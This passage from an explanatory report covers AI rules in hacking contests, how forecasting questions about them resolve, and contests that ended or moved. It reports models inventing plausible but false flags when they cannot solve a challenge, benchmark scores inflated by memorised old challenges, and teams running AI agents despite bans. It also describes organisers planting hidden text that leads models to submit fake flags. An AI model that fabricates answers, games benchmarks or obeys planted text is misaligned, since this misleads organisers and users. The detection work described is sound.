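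Memorised answers are harder to detect, because the old challenges may have been easier. Lee and colleagues use CTFtime weights as a rough measure of difficulty and find the two sets broadly comparable. But the weights depend on players' votes, and players don't vote on difficulty alone. In another vote recorded by CTFtime (2026), a player praised an event's challenges and its section for teams that used little AI, and hoped for more stable servers next time.

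When the researchers told two of the models to rely on reasoning instead of prior knowledge of the challenge, the models' success rate on the old challenges fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. The drop is consistent with memorisation, but a prompt can't remove what a model learned in training, and this one may also have discouraged the models from using helpful knowledge. Lee and colleagues call their evidence on the causes suggestive. Their results still support using old benchmarks to rank models, since the three models finished in the same order on both sets of challenges.

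New challenges can also resemble old ones, as many of DARPA's planted flaws did. Include Security points out that easier challenges are often small variations on problems with public solutions, so an agent can still reuse a familiar method.

The live experiment also shows that a public scoreboard can reveal little about the entrants. All six pairs shared one team account, and the software forwarded only the first correct flag for each challenge. This kept five extra teams off the scoreboard, but the account's score combined the solves of all six pairs, so anyone who took it for one agent's score would have overestimated that agent.

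### RITSEC: looking for AI under a ban

RITSEC, a student group at the Rochester Institute of Technology, banned autonomous AI solving at its contest from 3 to 5 April 2026. The contest's challenges lead explains on sylvie.fyi (2026) that players could still ask a chatbot about a general concept, such as a common type of website attack, but couldn't give a model the challenge files or anything derived from them. The written rule only mentioned using AI to "autonomously solve challenges", so players might have thought they could use a model if they supervised it closely.

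A second rule required teams to submit each flag as soon as they found it. Without this rule, a team that submitted several difficult flags within minutes could have claimed that it had found them earlier and held them back.

The challenges lead wrote 12 of the 36 challenges and designed several of them to expose AI use. One hid a small program inside a web page's styling code. A skilled person would need perhaps 20 to 30 minutes to recognise and extract the program and work backwards to the flag, while a model could do so almost immediately. The organisers measured the time between a team's first, introductory flag and its solve. They didn't disqualify anyone for speed on these challenges alone, but they required fast teams to explain their solutions. Players who had done the work usually explained it enthusiastically, while many others sent neatly formatted text that a model had obviously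 written.

Most disqualifications came from careless players submitting flags that a model had invented. A model that can't solve a challenge but has the answer format may make up a plausible flag. A person working through the challenge would have no reason to arrive at that string.

This method detects AI agents only when they submit a wrong flag, so it misses those that find the right one or check their answers first. As models improve, the organisers' best evidence will probably become rarer even if just as many teams cheat. The challenges lead doubted that the methods would still work a year later.

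The organisers disqualified slightly more than 100 of about 800 teams. Of the 50 teams ranked highest on CTFtime at the time, 36 took part and 28 of them were disqualified. Some players had cheated without telling their teammates, so a disqualification doesn't show that the whole team used AI. The organisers checked only the leading teams and thought they would have found many more violations further down.

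The final standings give some support to that suspicion. CTFtime (2026) still lists teams called "codexteam1775352294" and "codexteam1775354458", in 190th and 252nd place. The names suggest OpenAI's Codex, and the numbers look like Unix timestamps (seconds since 1970) from the early hours of 5 April UTC, during the contest. A script or an agent probably created those accounts, though the names don't prove how the teams found their flags.

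Enforcement also produced at least one mistake. Of roughly 20 appeals, one succeeded, and the reinstated team, WombatWarfare, finished fourth.

According to the challenges lead, one of the disqualified teams, jeanclaude, was run by Anthropic staff, and another was from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and said it was adding safeguards. A team called jeanclaude had come 25th at BSidesSF two weeks earlier. If it was the same team, its AI system has a public rank at BSidesSF but none at the later event, for reasons unrelated to its performance.

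### BYUCTF and LakeCTF: bans with different enforcement

At BYUCTF 2026, another student-run contest, organisers banned 65 teams before they had ten they considered clean. camel4.dev's *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (2026), an account by one of the organisers, reports that the first 21 teams were all banned, so the official winner was probably 22nd when play ended. The figure of 65 is not a count of AI users, because some teams were banned for other offences, such as using a second account to get around limits on wrong answers. The organisers also found AI use hard to prove in many cases.

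LakeCTF, run by students and staff at the Swiss university EPFL, adopted a broader ban. *The no-LLM policy* excludes all generative AI, including code completion, except for machine translation. The organisers say they won't enforce the ban. They rely on trust, as they do for the rule against sharing flags, because a determined player could run a model on their own laptop.

The 2026 final took place in person, with 80 players in ten teams. EPFL (2026) reports eight hours of play and about 20 challenges, which included playing the video game Mortal Kombat and fetching a plastic duck from a paddling pool with string. Playing in one hall makes cheating riskier, even without monitoring. The winner, pls carry :3, scored 1,843 points, 14 more than the second team, and the last team scored 657. The scores were much more spread out than at the top of BSidesSF, but the harder challenges and short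 playing time may explain this as much as the ban does.

The players whom EPFL quotes enjoyed the change. The result says nothing about how an AI team would have done, because none could enter. (Software alone would also have struggled with the duck.)

### Separate divisions and challenges built around agents

Some organisers tried to keep both players who use AI agents and players who don't. UMassCTF's *“Old Fashioned” Division* (2026) describes two scoreboards for the same challenges. Players in the Old Fashioned division could ask chatbots for help and use them to write scripts, but couldn't hand a whole challenge to an agent. The regular division allowed agents and offered all the prizes, so that cheating in the Old Fashioned division would bring no reward.

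Only regular-division results at UMassCTF counted on CTFtime. Old Fashioned teams that wanted rating points could also submit the same flags in the regular division, so its scoreboard could include teams that had used no agents. A question about how well "AI teams" did at UMassCTF therefore couldn't treat every team in the regular division as an AI team. According to sylvie.fyi, KalmarCTF similarly let teams declare that they had made little use of AI, again without a prize for doing so.

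A June contest instead tried to make challenges that agents would find difficult. CTFtime (2026) lists 380 teams and quotes the organisers' warning that the challenges "might still be sloppable". Include Security's interviews with experienced players suggest why this is hard to do well. Puzzles that depend on guessing can defeat a model, but people don't enjoy them. Challenges based on poorly documented software are more promising, particularly where the documentation contradicts the code.

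The International Capture The Flag (iCTF) added a new kind of task. The ACTION Institute (2026), which helps run the contest, reports that 16 of the 39 challenges in the March high-school division were "agentic", meaning that they dealt with AI agents and their growing role in security. The new material could therefore explain a rise or fall from 2025 in the share of challenges solved. The "agentic" label also doesn't show whether an agent was the target, the tool or both, so a question writer would have to check each challenge before counting a solve as evidence of AI hacking ability.

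The high-school winner was tjcsc, from Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology. A team with that name came second at BSidesSF the following week with the maximum score. It may be an exceptionally good team, but because it tied with Veria Labs at the maximum, their scores can't be used to compare their abilities.

An AI contest at CSAW, a student security event, comes closest to establishing whether people or AI did the work. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes three categories: people working with a model, autonomous agents, and a mixture. Teams had to submit their conversation logs or a record of the agent's actions, and a correct flag earned no points if the record didn't show how the team had found it. A resolver could use these records to check a claim that an agent worked alone. The overall winner is less informative because, in 2025,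 creativity made up 50% of the score and solving challenges only 30%.

### Can a ban work, and should organisers want one?

Supporters of bans mainly worry about beginners and challenge writers. LakeCTF's organizers argue that beginners lose the motivation to learn when their peers can get answers from a chatbot, and that writers don't want to spend weeks on a challenge that an agent will solve in minutes. They considered allowing only free models, but decided against it because free models are improving too and a complete ban is easier to understand.

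*The CTF scene is dead*, however, argues that such rules are almost impossible to enforce in open online events. Its writer doesn't welcome the result, and compares it to letting chess players use computers during a match. OtterSec also rejects a general ban but is more hopeful about contests in which everyone uses AI. It wants organisers to replace pass-or-fail challenges with ones where teams can keep improving on each other's results.

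OtterSec's Michael Debono tried this in June 2026 with a shooting game. Teams had to work out how the game communicated with its server, then write bots and cheats to beat the other teams. There was no maximum score for everyone to reach, and Debono thought the ranking reflected each team's effort well. It's still unclear how to do the same for cryptography or website attacks.

RITSEC's experience fits parts of both arguments. Its organisers caught many leading teams, so an online ban can have some effect. But they needed specially designed challenges and extensive manual checking, and nobody knows how many careful AI users they missed. Bans look more practical in person, where OtterSec itself, one of LakeCTF's sponsors, sees more room for them.

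Separate divisions avoid some of this policing, and Shapira expects contests to split permanently into AI and human competitions. Organisers would still have to decide how much AI help human competitors may use. Shapira asks whether a player could use a model to explain a tool's manual, or to write routine code while doing the main research by hand. Organisers will probably answer differently, which would make their results harder to compare.

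Players also disagree. LakeCTF says nearly everyone recognises a problem, but *CTFs and AI* reports that 80% of respondents to a feedback form at Ph0wn, another 2026 contest, held no grudge against AI. Each group chose to attend a particular event, so neither is a good sample of all players.

### What the AI rule does to a forecast

As with DEF CON, a forecaster asked "Will an AI team win RITSEC CTF in 2027?" would have to predict whether the rules will allow one before considering how capable AI will be, because an enforced ban makes the answer no. The ban may not last, since the challenges lead called the 2026 policy an experiment and didn't think it suited most events.

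A ban also doesn't guarantee that the official winner played without AI. Suppose ten strong teams secretly use agents and the organisers have an 80% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one goes undetected is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The real detection rate is unknown, but unless it is very high, forecasters can't infer much about who used AI from the absence of declared AI teams.

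Enforcement can also change the winner after play ends. BYUCTF's organisers took days to publish their final ranking, and a resolver who used the earlier scoreboard would have named as winner a team the organisers later banned.

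## Contests that ended, paused or moved

Hacking contests often don't return the next year, so a forecasting question about next year's edition may have no contest to resolve it. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, identified 129 hacking contests in China since 2004 and found that 54 of them, or 42%, had recurred at least once a year. This figure is only a rough guide, because some of the contests were too new to have recurred and famous contests probably last longer than most. But several famous contests have also ended, changed form or paused for years.

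### The AI Cyber Challenge ended on schedule

DARPA planned the AI Cyber Challenge as a single two-year contest, which ended in August 2025. On the page for its podcast about the contest, DARPA writes that "although the competition is over, the challenge continues", but it then discusses the released systems rather than another edition. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have announced a successor.

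Suppose that on the day of the awards somebody had asked, "At the next AI Cyber Challenge, will the systems find at least 90% of the planted flaws?", with a deadline at the end of 2026. If a missing event counts as no, this question is about to resolve no, even if AI systems could now find every flaw. Annulment doesn't fit well either, because Metaculus annuls a question when events overturn a key assumption, and DARPA had never given anyone a reason to assume there would be a second edition.

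When a contest ends, a judge might look for a substitute. DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for machines, ended in 2016, and DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge seven years later. Zhang and colleagues call the newer contest a "spiritual successor" because both required fully autonomous systems. But only the 2016 machines attacked one another's programs. The 2025 results therefore couldn't have resolved a 2016 forecast of how many rivals the next winner would exploit, even if the judge considered the two contests closely related.

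A second AI Cyber Challenge might differ from the first just as much. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems could write their own harnesses or attack competitors' patches. They also propose separate tracks for small budgets and for open-source language models. Without the ready-made harnesses of 2025, much better systems might still find a smaller share of the planted flaws.

A forecaster also can't easily rerun the old contest. The archive has the software for recomputing the scores, but the competing systems are harder to get running again. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined all seven in *OSS-CRS* and found that each depended on the contest's cloud setup, which no longer exists. The winning system, Atlantis, needs more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Four of the seven teams have since published a standalone version or a guide to running their system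 locally.

Chin and colleagues, who include Team Atlanta's leader, also built a framework for running such systems on ordinary computers. After moving Atlantis to it, they found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects. Woeste reports that the industry group OpenSSF now hosts this framework and FuzzingBrain. The contest's technology is still in use, but there is no new scoreboard or winner that could resolve a forecasting question.

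A resolver who searches for "AI Cyber Challenge prizes 2026" might wrongly conclude that a new edition took place, because the follow-up prizes ran until March 2026. The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025) explains that this money was for teams that showed they had deployed their technology in critical infrastructure, in which ARPA-H included hospital systems.

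### Google kept the name Pwnium and dropped the contest

For several years Google ran Pwnium, a contest for hacking its Chrome software, at CanSecWest, a security conference in Vancouver. Researchers had one day to present their exploits. The 2014 prize fund was "e million" dollars (about $2.7 million), a joking reference to the mathematical constant e.

On 24 February 2015, around the time Google usually published the contest rules, *Pwnium V* (Willis, 2015) announced that a year-round reward programme would replace the one-day event. Willis gave three reasons. Entrants had needed to have a working chain of flaws ready in March, register in advance, travel to the conference and get a good time slot. The contest also encouraged hoarding, because a researcher who found a flaw in June did better to keep it until March, which left users exposed even though somebody else might find the same flaw.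 Finally, Google's handful of past participants had said, when asked, that they wanted to report flaws all year.

A forecaster might have asked in March 2014, "At Pwnium 2015, will anyone win the top prize for breaking into Chrome OS?" People could reasonably have resolved this in three ways:

- No, because there was no contest at which to win a prize.
- Annulled, because Google had announced a contest at about the same time each year and then stopped. The case for annulment is much better here than for the AI Cyber Challenge.
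- Yes, if anyone collected the new top reward of $50,000 during 2015. Google had presented the programme as the fifth Pwnium, after all, and joked that this one would never end.

Under the last reading, entrants have a year instead of a day. The extra time probably helps them less than it seems, because under the old rules many would have saved what they found for contest day. But they also no longer have to travel or meet a fixed date, so a yes resolution would be easier to reach than the forecasters assumed.

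The new programme wasn't guaranteed to last either. Willis warned that Google could cancel or change it at any time.

### Pwn2Own's spring contest moved to Berlin

Pwn2Own also started at CanSecWest, in 2007, and its spring event stayed in Vancouver until 2024. On 24 February 2025, Childs (2025) announced in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin and Introducing an AI Category* that the event would move to OffensiveCon in Berlin. He praised CanSecWest as a host, but wrote that OffensiveCon had become one of the best events for people who work on attacks and that the organisers wanted to reach the right people.

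Taken literally, the question "Will anyone break out of Hyper-V at Pwn2Own Vancouver 2025?" had no matching event, because the contest had moved to Berlin. Most judges would probably have accepted Berlin as the same contest. The organiser was the same, most of the categories returned, and Childs described the change as relocating an existing event. He also referred to the 2024 winner, Manfred Paul, as last year's Master of Pwn. But a judge could have cited Childs to annul the question too. In *Pwn2Own Berlin*, Childs (2025) welcomed readers to the "inaugural" contest there, and in 2026 he called the next one the second.

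The date also changed. CanSecWest normally takes place in March, but the Berlin contest opened on 15 May. A forecasting question that closed at the end of April would have expired before the contest began, even if it named no city.

A question that omits both the city and the date can also resolve on the wrong contest. Trend Micro's *Pwn2Own* lists three events a year, so a question written in April 2024 about "the next Pwn2Own" would have resolved on the autumn contest in Ireland. That contest, which the Zero Day Initiative says began in Amsterdam as Mobile Pwn2Own, centres on phones, so a forecaster thinking of Hyper-V would have been scored on the wrong event.

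Even if everyone accepts Berlin as the same event, its totals aren't fully comparable with Vancouver's, because the 2025 contest added a category with six AI targets. A question about total prize money or zero-days would have resolved without dispute, but partly on products that weren't on the target list when forecasters answered it.

### The Tianfu Cup disappeared and came back in secret

In 2017 Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, publicly argued that vulnerabilities Chinese researchers found should stay in China. The government took the same view, and from 2018 Chinese teams, which had been among the strongest at Pwn2Own, stopped entering hacking contests abroad. The Tianfu Cup started in China as an alternative.

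Because of the withdrawal, a question like "Will a Chinese team win Pwn2Own in 2018?" would have resolved to no. There would have been no grounds to annul it, since the contest still took place, but the result would not have measured how good Chinese hackers were. The same thing could happen to a question about AI if a government or a developer kept the best systems out of public contests.

Entrants to the Tianfu Cup reportedly had to give their findings to the government rather than to the products' makers. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that in 2019 Google linked a flaw from the first Cup to a hacking campaign against Uyghurs, an ethnic minority that the Chinese state has persecuted. The contest was still quite public at its height. According to *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy*, participants in 2021 earned $1.9 million for exploits against products including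 Windows, iOS and Chrome.

The contest then missed 2024 and 2025, for unclear reasons. It returned on 29 and 30 January 2026, and the research firm Natto Thoughts believes that China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, now organises it. VPN Central's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy* reports that the ministry announced it only 13 days beforehand, with a prize pool of about $140,000. The contest's website blocked visitors from outside China and went offline afterwards. VPN Central isn't a strong source for these details, but both accounts agree that the organisers published very little.

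Someone might have asked in January 2025, "At the next Tianfu Cup, will anyone break into an iPhone?" If the deadline had been the end of 2025, the contest would not have taken place in time, and the platform would have had to resolve the question as no or annul it. If the deadline had been a few months later, the contest would have taken place, but the public doesn't know whether anyone broke into the iPhone 17, which was reportedly on the list of targets. Metaculus would presumably label that outcome Ambiguous. But if the criterion said "no, unless official results show otherwise", the question would have resolved no even if a team had broken into the phone.

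### Has AI ended any contests yet?

No organiser of an established contest appears to have publicly said it cancelled or suspended an event in 2025 or 2026 because of AI. Most capture-the-flag contests still run, though many players have declared them dead, meaning that the old kind of competition is gone.

The lack of announcements is weak evidence, because organisers who lose interest can stop running a contest without announcing it. According to OtterSec, they might lose interest because writing a challenge takes a lot of work, and a writer who wants to teach something gets no useful feedback if players hand the challenge to a model. If a student club skips a year for that reason without saying so, outsiders will have trouble telling it apart from a club that skipped because its best members graduated.

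Organisers say they are redesigning contests because of AI. UCSB's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026) presents that contest's new challenges about AI agents as a response to changes in security work. CyLab Academy reports that contest platforms have started to let organisers switch AI use on or off. The link to AI is less direct at Pwn2Own. The Zero Day Initiative said it introduced new entry limits because of the number of registrations and late entries for Berlin, and Childs separately attributed the rise in entries to researchers' use of AI.

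Some redesigns aim to make models fail. *CTFs and AI*, by an organiser of the Ph0wn contest, lists several methods:

- Organisers can hide text in a challenge that leads a model to submit a fake flag. This needs careful tuning and works for only a couple of months.
- They can give the instructions in a video, though the files are large.
- They can build their own contest website, which stops ready-made agents from downloading the challenges until somebody adapts one.
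- At a live event, they can redirect AI websites to a fake one, but players get around this with mobile data.

None of this changes a contest's name or date, so a rule for missing events would never apply. Yet the share of challenges an AI agent solved could fall from 80% one year to 50% the next just because the organisers had set better traps.

A change of name can matter much less. In May 2026 picoCTF's website became the CyLab Security Academy. According to the site's notice, which doesn't mention AI, existing users will keep their accounts and progress. The new name alone would be a poor reason to annul a question about "picoCTF 2027".

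### What each default does to a forecast

If a question resolves to "no" when the contest isn't held, the forecast depends on the organiser's plans as well as on AI. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a contest returns in its usual form and a 60% chance that an AI team wins if it does. The forecast should then be 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. If the main sponsor pulls out and the chance of a return drops to 35%, the forecast falls to 21%, and a reader could easily think the drop reflects lower expectations of AI.

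This default also lets forecasters score well without knowing anything about AI. Anyone who knew that DARPA had planned only one AI Cyber Challenge could have put 1% on any question about the next one and received an excellent score.

Annulment avoids both problems when organisers cancel a contest for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a pandemic. Forecasters can then ignore the chance of cancellation and estimate how an AI team would do if the contest ran. But if organisers are more likely to cancel or transform a contest when AI is strong, annulment removes the questions on which AI would have done best.

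An invented example shows how large the effect could be. It has 100 contests, each with a question about whether an AI team will win. In half of them the AI entrants are strong and would win 90% of the time, and in the other half they are weak and would win 10% of the time. Organisers hold 40% of the contests with strong AI entrants as planned, and 80% of those with weak ones.

| | AI strong | AI weak | Total |
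|---|---|---|---|
| Contests planned | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| AI would win if all went ahead | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Contests that go ahead | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| AI wins | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Wins lost to cancellation | 27 | 1 | 28 |

AI would have won half of the 100 contests if all of them had been held. If questions about missing events are annulled, its recorded win rate is 22 out of 60, or 37%. If those questions resolve as no, the rate is 22 out of 100, which is even further from half. A forecaster who gave every question a 50% chance would have been right about AI on average, but would seem to have overestimated it.

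Even with annulment, a forecaster who could tell the two groups apart, and gave 90% to one and 10% to the other, would look accurate. But annulment would distort the overall record, which would contain only 20 of the 50 contests with strong AI. That record would mislead anyone who used it to judge how fast AI was improving or whether forecasters tend to expect too much of it.

The bias may not run in this direction. Stronger AI also leads people to start contests, as DARPA did in 2023, and so far organisers seem more inclined to change their rules than to cancel. An annulment clause that covers only cancelled events would therefore rarely apply. A clause that also covers major rule changes would apply more often, especially to contests that AI had affected.

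The remaining option is to let a judge decide whether the new event is close enough to the old one. A question about Pwn2Own could then have been resolved even after the contest changed city. But forecasters would have to predict the judge's decision as well as the contest's result. Organisers' descriptions don't help much, since Google kept the name of a contest it had abolished and Childs called a relocated one "inaugural".

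Judges also usually rule only when a question is due to resolve, and by then they know who won. A judge who thinks AI is overrated may then find it easier to decide that a contest won by an AI was a different event from the one in the question. Judges can avoid this by ruling as soon as the organiser announces the change. For Pwn2Own, that would have been more than eleven weeks before the first attempt in Berlin.

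## Writing a question on a contest: a comparison and a worked example

No contest so far gives forecasters both realistic targets and a reliable record of what AI did.

| Contest | Flaws and scoring | Targets known beforehand | Next edition | Who may enter | Record of AI use | Who publishes the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, 2025 final | Mostly planted flaws; DARPA's formula | No | None announced | Seven qualified automated systems | Yes, all entrants were autonomous | DARPA |
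| Pwn2Own, 2026 | Real, previously unknown flaws; points follow the listed prizes | Yes, at least nine weeks ahead | Expected in 2027 | Registered adults; in Ireland, mostly people with past bounties | Informal only | Zero Day Initiative |
| DEF CON CTF final, 2026 | Planted flaws; each new organiser changes the scoring | No | August 2027 | Teams that qualify; no known place for AI teams | Teams declared an AI policy at the qualifier | The organisers |
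| AI teams against people (NeuroGrid, Codegate) | Puzzles | No | Format varies | Open sign-up at NeuroGrid; invitation for Codegate's AI | By team, but not how much people helped | The organisers |
| Open online CTFs | Puzzles | No | Often yearly, never certain | Anyone, under AI rules from none to a full ban | Rarely | The organisers, then CTFtime |

In every row, the organiser writes the rules, keeps the score and announces the result. The contests differ most in how they deal with AI. DARPA cut the teams off from their systems, so the systems had to work without human help, but its contest used mostly planted flaws and has ended. The Zero Day Initiative has contestants attack products that people use, but doesn't publish how they found the flaws. Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark for companies partly separated AI work from human work by giving AI agents their own accounts, 2.7% of the total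 according to Help Net Security, but these don't show how much agents helped people.

Entry rules are the least stable of the four properties. Pwn2Own added its bounty condition eleven weeks before a contest, RITSEC called its AI ban an experiment, and nobody outside the organising group seems to know whether an AI team could play in the next DEF CON final.

### One forecast made of four

"Will an AI win a top-three place at the DEF CON CTF final by 2028?" sounds like a question about how well AI can hack. Suppose a forecaster works out an answer for a single final, using these invented numbers:

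- The contest takes place: 0.95.
- If it does, the organisers admit AI teams: 0.3.
- If they do, a capable AI team enters and qualifies: 0.4.
- If one competes, it finishes in the top three: 0.7.

Each number assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, so the forecaster can multiply them:

0.95 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.0798, or about 8%.

The organisers then hint that they will welcome AI teams, and the forecaster raises the second number to 0.9. The forecast triples to 24%, although no AI system has improved. Suppose instead that the rules stay as uncertain as before, but a new model makes a top-three place certain for any AI team that competes. The forecast rises from 8% to only 11%. Someone who followed only the overall forecast would wrongly conclude that AI had advanced more in the first case.

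In practice the four numbers would depend on one another. If the rules admitted AI teams, developers would have a reason to build an entrant, so the 0.4 would probably rise too. Organisers might also exclude AI teams because they expect those teams to win, in which case a low chance of admission would be a sign of strong AI. The question as worded doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

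The outcome would also be very weak evidence of who had forecast well. If one forecaster says 8%, another says 24%, and the question resolves no, the first gave that result a 92% probability and the second gave it 76%, so the result only slightly favors the first.

### Rewriting the question

Metaculus advises writers to define their terms, plan for edge cases and give a fallback in case the source disappears. It also strongly discourages changes once a question is open, because people have already forecast on the old wording. The writer therefore has to allow for contest rules that the organisers haven't published yet.

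The question should first specify which year's final it covers. "By 2028" could mean before 2028 begins, which leaves only the 2027 final, or by the end of 2028, which adds another. If the chance were 8% at each final and the two were independent, including both would raise the forecast to about 15%. Metaculus' checklist asks for absolute dates, and DEF CON has scheduled its next Las Vegas convention, DEF CON 35, for August 5–8, 2027. The question should also specify the main contest. The AI Village ran a separate contest for autonomous agents at DEF CON, HalCTF, with its own central leaderboard, and a careless resolver could mistake an agent's third place there for third place in the final.

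The question should also name the organiser, but its resolution shouldn't depend on who that is. DEF CON appointed the Benevolent Bureau of Birds for 2026, and the group is due to stay until 2029. If the group left early, most forecasters would still regard the next main contest as the one they had forecast.

Defining an AI team is harder. In 2025, Georgia Tech described Blue Water's agent as an AI-powered tool brought by one of the competitors, and the organisers recognised the achievement at the closing ceremony. Blue Water was an AI-assisted team, because people played most of the final, but a definition that only requires "an AI to solve challenges" would count it as an AI team.

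The definition also has to cover work done overnight. According to Georgia Tech, the 2026 final had about seven hours of play on each of the first two days and two and a half on the third, and teams could keep working in between. A team might leave its agents alone while the network was open and have people write exploits at night. Some human help, such as restarting a crashed machine, is harmless, so the criterion should list what people may and may not do.

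Someone has to check this, and Metaculus doesn't let a question's author decide how it resolves. For questions of exceptional importance, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, one or more named people with authority to resolve the question, but a contest question would seldom qualify. It is more practical to rely on a public declaration that the team makes before play starts, so that a team that did well can't decide afterwards that its human members had contributed nothing. The drawback is that an AI team that kept quiet until it won wouldn't count. This approach also goes slightly against Metaculus' advice not to depend on anyone saying particular words, but the advice makes an exception for formal, well-defined terms, and an entry category on a registration form would be one.

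The question should name the organisers' final ranking as the resolution source and state clearly that the ranking itself decides the outcome. Unless the author stresses otherwise, Metaculus assumes that a question is about the true answer and that the named source is just a way to find it. Under that default, people could argue about a scoring error long after the contest. Such errors do happen, as when Order of the Overflow reported after the first day of the 2018 final that it had found and fixed a bug in how it computed scores.

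A deadline for corrections prevents the problem that arose when DARPA's count of planted flaws fell from 70 to 63. Metaculus can also resolve a question on early results and then resolve it again if the final ones differ. That suits an election, where people want a prompt answer, but waiting a few weeks for a hacking contest's final results does little harm. Georgia Tech's account of the 2026 result appeared ten days after the convention ended, so a deadline at the end of September should leave enough time.

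CTFtime is a reasonable fallback if the resolver knows the teams. Its standings for the 2025 final list the runner-up, Blue Water, only as an emoji of water droplets, and the last-place team as "organizers". Pages by people close to a contest can be less reliable. The ACTION Institute, whose director advises the AI Cyber Challenge finalist Shellphish, repeats the mistake of treating DARPA's $152 figure as the average cost to find and patch a vulnerability.

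The last step is to decide how the question resolves if the contest changes. A move or a new name shouldn't matter. If the final is cancelled, annulling the question keeps the forecast about hacking rather than the organisers' plans. The same applies if the organisers bar AI teams, although annulling will then leave out any year in which they barred AI because it was too strong. Someone who wants to know whether an AI will take a top-three place, whatever the reason, should have the question resolve "no" in both cases and accept the 8%.

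Here is one version that follows these choices:

> Will an AI team finish in the top three of the 2027 DEF CON CTF final? This question resolves yes if an AI team comes first, second or third in the final of DEF CON 35's main Capture the Flag contest, not a contest run by one of DEF CON's villages. DEF CON has scheduled the final for August 5–8, 2027, and the Benevolent Bureau of Birds is due to run it. An AI team is an entrant that the organisers list as autonomous, or whose members publicly announced before the final began that AI agents would do all the solving. Throughout the final, including overnight, people may maintain the team's equipment, restart its software and carry out physical tasks, but they may not choose targets, write or edit exploits or patches, or give the agents hints. If the team or the organisers state publicly that people did more than this, the entrant does not count.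 An invited team counts if it appears in the final ranking. The question resolves according to the organisers' final ranking as it stands at 23:59 UTC on September 30, 2027, even if they correct it later. If they have published no ranking by then, it resolves according to DEF CON's own announcement or, failing that, CTFtime's standings. The final still counts if its city, dates, name or organising group changes, as long as DEF CON presents it as its main CTF and it ends by September 15, 2027. Metaculus will annul the question if no such final takes place, if the organisers refuse a place to an AI team that qualified, or if the rules bar AI teams and none competes. A rule that people must lead every team counts as barring AI teams, but rules that do not mention AI teams do not. If AI teams may compete and none finishes in the top three, the question resolves no.

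Metaculus suggests closing a question about a scheduled contest just before the contest starts, but here the qualifier will settle much of the answer months earlier. Anyone forecasting in July 2027 could see whether an AI team had qualified, and would give a probability close to zero if none had. The qualifier was in mid-April in 2025 and late May in 2026, so a closing date of March 31, 2027 would probably fall before the next one.

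With the invented numbers, the forecast for the new version is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%. It stays at 28% whether the chance of admission is 0.3 or 0.9, provided the other two numbers don't change. A "no" on the new version could still mean either that an AI team played and lost or that no developer entered.

### Asking only about finals with an AI team

A writer can remove that ambiguity with a conditional question: "If an AI team competes in the 2027 final, will it finish in the top three?" The platform annuls the question if no AI team competes.

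| Version | Forecast if the chance of admission is 0.3 | Forecast if it is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, for one final | 8% | 24% |
| Rewritten, with annulment if the final is cancelled or closed to AI | 28% | 28% |
| Conditional on an AI team competing | 70% | 70% |

Metaculus has a tool for this called a conditional pair, which links two ordinary yes-or-no questions. The parent would be "Will an AI team compete in the 2027 final?" and the child "Will an AI team finish in the top three?" Forecasters estimate the child's probability twice, once assuming the parent resolves yes and once assuming it resolves no. When the parent resolves, Metaculus annuls the half that assumed the wrong answer. The second half is pointless in this example, since a team that doesn't compete can't finish in the top three, but the parent is still useful. Its forecast would be 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.4, or about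 11%, so readers can see that the 70% applies to an unlikely situation.

It also means there is an 89% chance that the platform will never score the 70% forecast, which gives forecasters little reason to spend much time on it. In *Conditional Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson lists thin markets, where few people trade, among the possible problems with such questions.

The 70% also depends on which systems enter, because developers test their systems before deciding whether to compete. It is therefore not the chance that the best AI of the day would beat nearly all of the world's top teams. Suppose the best available system in 2027 is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one would have an 80% chance of a top-three place in the final, and a weak one would have none. Developers can mostly tell which they have, so a strong system enters and qualifies 70% of the time and a weak one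 10%.

The chance that an AI team competes is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4, as before. The chance of a top-three place, if one competes, is

(0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8) / 0.4 = 0.7.

But if somebody put the best available system into the final regardless of its prospects, its chance would be 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. The other 30 percentage points come from the developers' choice of when to enter, and from the qualifier, which removes weak systems.

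The blogger Dynomight explains the general problem in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, which is about using conditional markets to make decisions. A conditional forecast estimates P(A|B), the chance of A given that someone observes B. That can differ from P(A|do(B)), the chance of A if someone makes B happen. In Dynomight's example, you think a bent coin has a 40% chance of landing heads. You can buy a contract that pays $1 for heads, but a computer scans the coin before the toss, and the seller refunds you unless the scan shows that heads is more likely than tails. The contract is now worth at least 50 cents to you, because the bet only goes ahead if the coin favours heads. In the contest, the developer's private testing has the same effect as the scan.

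*Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes the same structure in terms of a common cause. In a contest, a system's quality influences both whether it enters and how it finishes, so a high success rate among entrants doesn't mean that other systems would do as well if they entered.

The strength of the effect at DEF CON is uncertain. Anthropic entered Claude in the 2025 qualifier without expecting it to do well, and Claude solved nothing. If some developers enter to learn or to publish a measurement, the conditional forecast will be closer to the 40%. Companies that sell hacking tools have more reason to stay away when they expect to lose, which may be why some start-ups declined Palisade's invitation in 2025.

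The 70% is the right number for a journalist who hears that an AI team has qualified and wants to know its chances, but it is too high for someone who wants to know how good AI has become. A sponsor could get closer to the second number by promising in advance to enter whichever public model ranks highest on a set date, with standard software and whatever its prospects. The organisers would have to agree to admit it. The developer would no longer choose whether to enter, though the result would still measure only one model in one setup.

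### What a result implies about attackers

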